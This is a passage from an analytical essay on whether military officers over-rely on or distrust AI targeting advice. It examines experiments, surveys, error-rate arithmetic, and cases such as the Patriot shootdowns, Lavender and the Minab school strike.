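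He gives less weight to familiarity with AI than to whether a state is confident that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has little reason to hand early warning to an unproven algorithm, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may take the risk, however well its officers understand AI. He presents this as theory, and says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

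## What have studies of serving officers and security professionals found?

In two experiments published in July 2026, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve simulated strikes when the target information came from an AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers. This does not necessarily contradict the drone experiment, in which American civilians usually gave way to a robot, because only the Israeli study compared a machine with a human source.

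In most other studies, professionals report what they think of military AI, or which kinds of system they would trust, but do not receive an AI recommendation to accept or reject.

### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents the Israeli experiments, which Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran with Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). "Military personnel" includes people who never approve strikes, but this sample is still far closer to the real users than a sample of the public.

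The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a plan written before the results, describes how participants would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers would then compare how much participants deferred to each source. The experiments therefore recorded decisions made with advice, although the strikes were imaginary.

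Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved more strikes based on information from human officers than from the system, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

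The abstract calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give the direction of the difference, but not its size or the accuracy of the advice. Without knowing the accuracy, we can't tell from a comparison between two sources of advice whether people rely too much on either one.

Suppose officers review 100 targets nominated by an AI and 100 nominated by human analysts, and each set includes 20 civilians mistaken for fighters. The officers approve strikes on 12 of the 20 civilians nominated by the analysts and 10 of the 20 nominated by the AI. A comparison of the two sources would find aversion to the AI and no automation bias, even though the officers approved strikes on ten civilians the AI had misidentified.

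### Is it aversion to refuse a risky strike?

Refusing the AI's targets isn't necessarily a mistake either. It counts as algorithm aversion only if the participants had good reason to think the system was accurate enough to rely on.

The stakes matter too. Let *q* be the chance that the source has identified the target correctly, and let *w* be how many times worse it is to strike a wrong target than to miss a right one. Someone who wants to do the least harm should approve the strike only if

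*w* < *q* / (1 − *q*).

If an officer thinks human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the limit is 9 for the analysts and 4 for the AI. The more bystanders a strike would kill, the worse it is to be wrong about the target, so *w* rises with collateral damage.

| How much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target (*w*) | On the analysts' word | On the AI's word |
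|---|---|---|
| 2 | Approve | Approve |
| 6 | Approve | Refuse |
| 12 | Refuse | Refuse |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest difference in believed accuracy can produce a gap that appears only when the stakes are higher, even if the officer has no special fear of machines. The officer is judging well if the real system is less accurate than human analysts, but is giving up valid targets for no good reason if it is equally accurate.

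The Israeli result also fits the drone experiment, where people were more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. People in both studies seem harder to persuade when the advice is to kill.

### What did the extra detail do?

The abstract attributes the narrower gap to "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the information or reasoning behind a recommendation. It adds that these features led users to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

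That is encouraging, but a smaller gap between AI and human sources doesn't show that decisions improved. The gap could have shrunk because people approved more of the AI's targets, fewer of the analysts', or both. If they approved more of the AI's targets, the detail helped only if the additional strikes were mostly on valid targets. A wrong nomination can include persuasive details, such as a real phone number linked to the wrong person. To test for calibrated reliance, researchers would have to add the same kind of detail to right and wrong nominations and see whether approval rose for the right ones and fell for the wrong ones.

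Some testimony from Israeli intelligence officers describes deference to AI rather than aversion to it. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six officers who had worked with AI targeting systems in the Gaza war. One user of Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants, said they spent 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer said they had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier.

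Six people who chose to speak to a journalist may not be typical, and an experiment with 2,015 participants is much better evidence of average preferences. But the two accounts can both be true, because an officer may prefer a human analyst's word when considering one strike carefully and still approve almost everything when dozens of nominations arrive in a day. The officer might also have spent 20 seconds on each human nomination, in which case the problem would be hurried review of any source.

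### How the war-college experiment worked

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied more senior officers, but asked them about hypothetical systems. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the officers from whom the US military draws its generals and admirals. Most respondents were aged 36 to 55.

The survey was a conjoint experiment. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. A list then described the technology by nine attributes:

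- the platform (on the ground, in the air or in space)
- its purpose, such as strikes, protection, intelligence collection or relaying communications
- its precision
- its autonomy, from manual operation to full autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulates it (nobody, the United States or an international body)
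- which other country has adopted it

Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Software chose the value of each attribute at random for every version. Because the values varied independently, Lushenko could compare the average rating of, say, the fully autonomous versions with that of the versions under partial human control. The other eight attributes should roughly balance out between the two sets.

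He rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 equals one step on the original scale. The table gives his main estimates from the model without additional controls.

| Change in the description | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths, rather than 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision, rather than moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| International regulation, rather than none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
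| Full autonomy, rather than partial human control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Intelligence collection, rather than strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Protection, rather than strikes | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| High contribution to the mission, rather than medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Such estimates are changes in an average rating, though Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. An effect of 0.11 means that the average rating rose by a little under half a step, not that another 11% of officers would trust the system.

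Civilian deaths affected officers' trust far more than any other factor. Officers trusted a system less if it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. Saving soldiers raised trust, and Lushenko puts the threshold at about 200 lives. The platform and the other countries using the technology had no clear effect, although some officers wrote that they felt less confident if an adversary had it.

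Full autonomy reduced officers' trust most in strikes, where the combination lowered it by a further 0.12. But they also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control between the human and the machine.

### How sceptical were the officers?

In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko concludes that service members can be sceptical of working alongside AI, but their ratings are more favourable than that suggests. Average trust for the different platforms and adopters was about 0.65, or 3.6 on the five-point scale, between neutral and trusting. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, and strike systems averaged about 0.61, judging from the figures for the other purposes. The only reported average below the midpoint was 0.47, for systems that killed the most civilians.

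The evidence for international regulation is also weaker than Lushenko's emphasis on it suggests. Average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Officers seem to have wanted some regulation without caring much whether it was American or international.

The smallest effects also need caution because Lushenko treats results as significant at the 10% level. The effect of using AI for protection is significant only at that level. The nine attributes produced more than 20 comparisons, so about two would reach it by chance even if no attribute had an effect. The effects of civilian deaths, precision and autonomy are much more secure, with p-values below 0.001.

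The sample was small. The Modern War Institute article reports nearly 100 usable responses and over 800 observations, which fits just under 100 officers rating nine versions each. The article calls the officers a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and says they don't represent the US military or even the Army and Navy. When Lushenko showed the officers the same version at the beginning and end, their two answers agreed 87% of the time, which suggests they answered carefully.

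The article and the 2026 paper almost certainly use the same data. Both describe an October 2023 survey at the same two colleges, with the same nine attributes and scale, and both quote the same comments from respondents. They should count as one study, so the later paper doesn't confirm the earlier article.

The article describes the survey as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield, while the paper describes it as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. The scenario fits the article's description better, because it involves a technology that an army uses in combat and never mentions an AI advising a leader. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes are likely to apply at every level of war, but suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

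Lushenko's experiment recorded hypothetical preferences. He says that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines, but no one in the survey had a machine's recommendation to defer to. The most influential attribute was the number of civilians the technology had killed, which the scenario stated. An officer approving a strike can't know that number in advance and has only an estimate, which may also come from software.

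### Cadets and national security practitioners

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

The cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong AI advice less often than young civilians did, although the survey answers seem to describe a group at risk of automation bias. These results don't contradict each other, because the survey respondents and the cadets came from different institutions and answered different questions. They do show that it would be risky to predict the aircraft result from the survey. Lushenko also cites his 2024 study with Robert Sparrow, which is again evidence about cadets'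 attitudes, for the finding that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

The most recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), asked a broader group of 111 officials, military officers and experts for their opinions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Some 87% had worked for the US government, and the median length of service across the sample was ten years. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they know much more about the subject than most people who use military software. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

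The military risk that respondents ranked highest was AI speeding up decisions beyond human command. They also named decision support and cyber defence among the largest military opportunities. These answers are compatible, since software that helps a commander decide faster can also leave less time to think.

In a separate ranking of threats to national security, 39% chose the gradual ceding of human agency to AI. When asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. These experts recognise the danger of relying too much on AI, but the survey didn't test whether they would avoid it themselves.

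### Why might a cautious officer approve a bad target?

An officer can set a high standard for a system and then have good reason to accept nearly everything it produces. One of Lushenko's respondents wrote that for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". If a system meets that standard with 95% of its nominations correct, an officer who reviews 40 a day will see two wrong ones on average. The standard doesn't help the officer identify those two, and a long run of good nominations makes it harder to stay alert for them.

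A system's accuracy can also vary from case to case. In the foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, write that the Pentagon's early algorithms failed where the data were dirtiest and the stakes highest. An officer may therefore be relying on a 95% record in cases where the system is right much less often.

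Officers' trust in a system also depends partly on things that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation is right. In the war-college survey, regulation raised trust nearly as much as maximum precision did. Good regulation may well make a system more accurate, but an officer can't use it to judge whether a particular target is a fighter. Lushenko suggests that officers may value approval by Congress partly because it helps shield commanders from blame. If so, that approval may make officers more comfortable accepting a recommendation without giving them any better reason to believe it.

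Officers trusted AI more when a person kept some control over it, but when officers approve strikes, they are that person. If knowing that a human checks the targets reassures them, they may check less carefully, which would make human control a weaker safeguard.

Officers may also have limited freedom to act on their doubts. Lushenko notes that they may have to adopt AI if politicians and senior commanders tell them to, and that leaders shape how subordinates respond to new technology. One respondent wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a big part of the military's future. Such an officer could distrust a system and still use it, much as the students in Skitka's flying task underrated their aid but followed most of its wrong instructions.

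### When would officers act on their distrust?

Stated distrust can still affect what officers do, especially when they have an alternative. The Modern War Institute article describes a 2017 study in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked the people who coordinate air support with ground troops about drones. Respondents preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when troops were under fire, although drone operators disputed the findings. This too was a stated preference, but someone who can request either kind of aircraft can easily act on it, whereas an officer with a single list of machine-nominated targets can only approve or reject them.

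It is easier to reject a target that can wait than a supposed enemy who is about to attack, because a wrong rejection in the second case may get the officer's own soldiers killed. The Israeli participants were more reluctant to approve when collateral damage was high, which suggests that some people do act on their doubts when a wrong approval would be the worse mistake.

People may also ignore an aid without saying they distrust it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The findings cast doubt on the usual assumption that people always give an AI's information at least some weight.

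Senior officers also help to decide which systems the military buys, how it tests them and what rules govern their use. A general who distrusts fully autonomous strikes can refuse to field a system that makes them, or require a second source for every target. Lushenko's war-college survey is better evidence about those choices than about how a tired officer will act after reviewing dozens of target nominations in a day.

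## How far do the results carry over to an officer approving a strike?

The experiments probably reflect real weaknesses in how people use advice, but we can't use their error rates to estimate how often officers approve bad targets. Officers are likely to be better at the task than survey participants, and they have colleagues who may catch a mistake. But they may be unable to inspect the data behind a nomination, they see wrong nominations much less often than participants do, and they may have orders to work fast.

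### How a nomination reaches approval

The US military, for example, uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the software classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank the targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Maven then sends targets up the chain of command for approval, as the think tank cep notes in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*.

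People also check targets, and have more time to do so when planners choose them in advance, as with a naval base. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual steps. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they would normally request a software comparison of old and new satellite images.

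A commander makes the final decision and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. A separate check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

The experiments compress all of this into one person, one picture and one piece of advice.

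### Do officers differ from the public?

Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public partly because fairly junior personnel do the task, and they expected professionals to do it no differently. They also argued that elites in nine countries would be hard to recruit, and that differences between them would make their answers hard to combine. Finally, they argued that the public is often a good stand-in for elites, who don't yet have the decades of experience with AI that would make them decide differently.

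For this last point, they cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. In 2022 Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. He also studied 43 years of opinion data on foreign policy, and found that many of the gaps between elites and the public came from demographic differences, such as education, rather than from the elites' expertise.

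This is good evidence that the public can be used to test whether a change, such as describing an AI as well tested, affects decisions. It gives less reason to apply the public's error rate to officers, because two groups can respond equally to a change and still have very different error rates to begin with.

In the same team's later experiment, Kahn and colleagues estimated a much lower commission error rate for cadets (8.3%) than for the public (18.2%). The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets also responded more to the description of the AI's testing, so the effect of changing the wording differed between the groups too.

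The researchers say the public's ability to represent elites matters less in the cadet study, because that study compares the two groups directly. That is fair, but their result still weakens the argument for the earlier sample, because Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect a difference on this task and the researchers then found one.

Officers would probably follow wrong automated advice less often than the public in the aircraft task. The mammogram experiment supports this, since experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, though they still followed many. But neither study tested officers on approving strikes, where the relevant skill is judging intelligence.

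### A picture with a guide, or a file of evidence

In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could catch a wrong identification by comparing the wing and tail with a guide. An officer may have no such guide. A nomination might rest on a pattern of phone calls, an informant's report or a label in a database, and the officer may see only the conclusion.

The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows how this can happen. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cites people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, who said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled the building a military target when it passed the file to Central Command. Someone who compared the nomination with that file would have found that they matched.

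An officer who can't easily check a system's advice would probably make more errors. Participants in the aircraft survey followed advice somewhat more in the harder rounds, where they couldn't see one of the features. In the drone task, where the photograph had disappeared, students changed roughly half of their correct answers when the robot gave a different one. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also links automation bias to how hard it is to check an automated aid's advice.

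Not all of the extra errors would come from automation bias, though, because an officer with no independent evidence may have no better guess than the system's. Training that officer to trust the system less would not help much. They would need access to the evidence or a second source.

Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks gave an answer before they saw the machine's. An officer who sees the nomination first has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiments may underestimate the machine's influence. They may also overestimate it, because participants had only two options, while an officer can delay the strike and ask for newer images. That should reduce errors if there is time and commanders accept the delay.

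### What changes when errors are rare?

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. No military would knowingly keep a system that told friend from enemy that poorly, so officers should see a much smaller share of wrong nominations. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, but the share of wrong nominations may be below 40% because analysts can discard many misidentified objects before anyone nominates them.

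Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. At the cadets' commission error rate of 8.3%, about four of the 50 would be approved, compared with about nine at the public's rate of 18.2%. The confidence intervals give ranges of two to six for the cadets and eight to 11 for the public. If half of the nominations were wrong, as in the experiment, the same rates would result in about 42 and 91 wrong targets being approved.

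These figures leave out reviewers who make the same mistake as the AI from the start and so never switch. In a real strike, they would also approve the wrong target. Practice accuracy (77% for the cadets and 52% for the public) gives a rough idea of how many such cases to add.

| Of 50 wrong nominations | Cadets' rates | Public's rates |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer starts with the right answer but follows the AI | 4 | 9 |
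| The reviewer makes the same mistake without help | 12 | 24 |
| Total approved | 16 | 33 |

The second row depends on skill at recognising aircraft, so it is weak evidence about officers who do different work. But it shows why a low commission error rate doesn't guarantee a safe review. A reviewer who can't recognise a bad target will approve it even if the machine has no influence on them.

The illustration also assumes that people catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, which is probably wrong. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. As tools became rarer, people were quicker to decide there was nothing to find.

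If officers' misses rose in the same proportion as in the step from one half to one tenth, the four and nine commission errors above would become about nine and 21. This is only a rough indication, because searching a picture for a tool differs from evaluating a nomination. Some of the increase is also sensible, since a person who knows that errors are rare should need more evidence before concluding they have found one.

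Skitka's flying task, which gave wrong instructions in six of 100 events, comes closer to the 5% in the example. Students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, and at that rate an officer would approve about 33 of the 50 wrong nominations. The students didn't have to commit to a first answer, so their 65% corresponds to the last row of the table.

Kahn and colleagues also cite Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy increases automation bias. But the comparison changes both the aid's accuracy and its consistency, so a consistently mediocre aid might also make people complacent.

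A more accurate system can still be safer overall. If it makes one tenth as many mistakes and people catch half as large a share of them, fewer bad targets usually get through. The risk is that planners will assume officers in service will catch the same share of errors as people did in tests where errors were common.

### Long use, fatigue and pressure to approve

The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes. An officer may use the same system every day for months, and in the nuclear experiment a run of only four successes seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI. In real use, an officer may also never learn which nominations were wrong. A strike on the wrong person can be recorded as a success, so the system may seem more reliable than it is.

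Tiredness probably makes omission errors more common. Norman Mackworth's studies of radar watchkeeping in the 1940s found that people missed more signals after about half an hour. The aircraft survey was too short to show this effect.

#### Quotas and speed

When a commander wants a certain number of strikes per day, each rejected target makes that number harder to reach. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average, and 13,000 in the first month. Reviewers will have worked in parallel and approved many targets beforehand, so 86 seconds isn't the review time per target, but the pace still leaves little time to reopen a file.

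Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Pressure to produce targets would probably raise commission errors, even among officers who distrust the software. The experiments didn't test this, because participants gained nothing by agreeing with the advice.

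#### Who has to answer for a mistake?

Officers are accountable for their decisions in a way that survey participants are not. Accountability could reduce errors, but the evidence is mixed. In the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

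Having to justify a decision may matter less than which mistakes an officer expects to be asked about. An officer who expects questions about a dead civilian has a reason to check the system's recommendation, but one who expects questions about a missed target, and can point to the recommendation if a strike goes wrong, has a reason to approve.

#### Does a team catch more?

Several people review most planned targets, which should lower the error rate if they work independently. If three independent reviewers each missed 18.2% of wrong nominations, only 0.6% would get past all three. But if all three read the same outdated record, they may all make the same mistake, in which case the second and third reviews add almost nothing.

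Skitka's research is also a reason for caution, because in an experiment with the flying task, two-person crews followed wrong instructions and missed unannounced events as often as people working alone. A legal review also gives less protection if the same software nominated the target and drafted the legal justification.

Maven may also reduce the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work that software now does better, but 20 people have fewer chances to notice that a building has changed.

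#### When the rules require reliance

Sometimes an officer follows a machine because procedure requires it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the US Navy's F/A-18. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer handles the take-off more safely than they can. This reliance isn't automation bias, because the machine's accuracy justifies it.

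The same kind of order is dangerous if the machine is less accurate than the people who wrote the rules believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this in the cadet study, and say that senior decision-makers would then be at fault, not the operator. They suggest testing for the problem with experiments on teams. A survey of individuals can't detect it, since nobody in the survey has orders to obey.

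### Does it matter that the public survey is from 2022?

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public before ChatGPT made chatbots widely familiar, and no repeat of the survey shows whether people have since become more or less willing to accept an AI's advice. The error rate could therefore have risen or fallen.

The advice has changed more clearly. In the experiment it was a short message about one aircraft, while a current system can write several paragraphs explaining why a building is a lawful target. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible instead of obviously broken. They also cite research finding that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Wrong target nominations are therefore probably harder to catch than the wrong messages in the survey. But in the Israeli targeting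 experiments, more detail made people evaluate advice more thoughtfully, so the effect may depend on what the explanation contains.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Real accidents can show whether the errors in the experiments also happen in war, and what else contributes to them. But they can't provide an error rate, because investigators look mainly at decisions that went wrong.

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them either automatically or after an operator confirms. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the Army had taught its operators to trust the system. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, training was largely rote drills, and the system had a reputation for success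 in the 1991 Gulf War.

In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. These were commission errors by trained soldiers, and they are the closest real counterpart to the mistake in the aircraft experiment.

The crews also faced a severe version of the rare-event problem. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of fighting included nine missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to stop and 41,000 aircraft flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

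Giving people more control did not immediately solve the problem. Breaking Defense reports that two of the Patriot's 11 launches hit allied aircraft, and that the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in charge. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years and wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

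Other explanations put more weight on the equipment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures, including poor displays and software, had caused the accidents. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery that hit the Tornado lacked its communications equipment, which was still in transit. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding traces accidents like these to the way militaries buy and develop software. He describes a Patriot computer that became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

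These explanations are compatible, since a crew can put too much trust in a system that other people designed badly. But there was a limit to what better judgment could have achieved, because an operator with a misleading display and no radio has little to check the machine against.

### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend.

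In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes a crew that did not seem to recognise the information the system showed. People cannot be averse to information they never took in. The Navy's own investigation blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data, which fits the second description better. Ding points to flaws in how the system was developed.

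Either way, the crew made a fatal mistake even though the machine had the right information. The Navy had several qualified sailors working on each identification, and its training warned them that parts of the system could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that favouring human decisions over automated ones, as the Navy did, does not remove the risk. An experiment that counts only commission errors would miss this kind of accident.

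### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the closest parallel to an officer quickly approving people nominated by a machine, but accounts of how officers used it conflict. Yuval Abraham's sources said that officers' 20-second checks mainly confirmed that the target was a man. They also said that the army had approved wide use of the system after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

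Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

That wouldn't make the approvals safe. If commanders accept a system that is 90% accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 nominations will be wrong, and someone still has to find them. An analyst who approves everything above the official threshold may be obeying orders rather than showing automation bias, but the effect on a wrongly identified person is the same. Both accounts could also be partly true, if some units checked carefully and others didn't. Records of how long each review took and how many nominations analysts rejected would settle much of the dispute.

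If the reports of 20-second reviews are accurate, the experiments probably understate automation bias. Participants in the aircraft task had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a single picture. An analyst with 20 seconds would have only a little longer to check a person's identity, their role and who else was nearby.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The strike on the Minab school killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, but a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military was still investigating, and Central Command would not comment on whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

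#### Were people or software to blame?

Former officials told Albergotti that people had caused the error. They said the base was probably on a list that analysts had built over many years, and that those analysts had missed both the changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

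Later reports support much of this. According to The Decoder's summary, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a September Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI, as well as faulty intelligence and old images. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that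 there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts can be right. People put the error into the database, and others may have failed to look for it because they thought software would. If so, the staff Bloomberg describes made an omission error by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the data were sound. Even a perfect result in the aircraft experiment would not show that an officer was protected against this kind of error.

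The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* complicates this explanation. It reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency". If the alerts were about this target, staff neglected a correct warning, and time pressure seems a better explanation than trust in a machine. The reports may concern different software, so one system may have given a warning while staff waited for one from another.

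#### What have official investigations found?

The Pentagon's full findings could clarify this, but officials were still withholding them in October 2026. Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Egypt Independent quotes an official who said investigators had given their findings to Central Command in April, and that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. The public evidence about Maven's role therefore comes mostly from anonymous sources.

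A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at the school and in a strike on the town of Lamerd. The finding concerns the legality of the strikes and doesn't establish whether an officer trusted a machine too much.

#### Would more software help?

Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps, and Palantir has built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Such tools could well have flagged the school. They could also make omission errors more likely when the tools miss a problem. In the experiment on electronic prescribing, people whose software failed to raise an alert missed more errors than people who had no software. The military could test for the same effect by planting outdated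 records in an exercise, setting the tool not to flag some of them, and counting how many the reviewers find.
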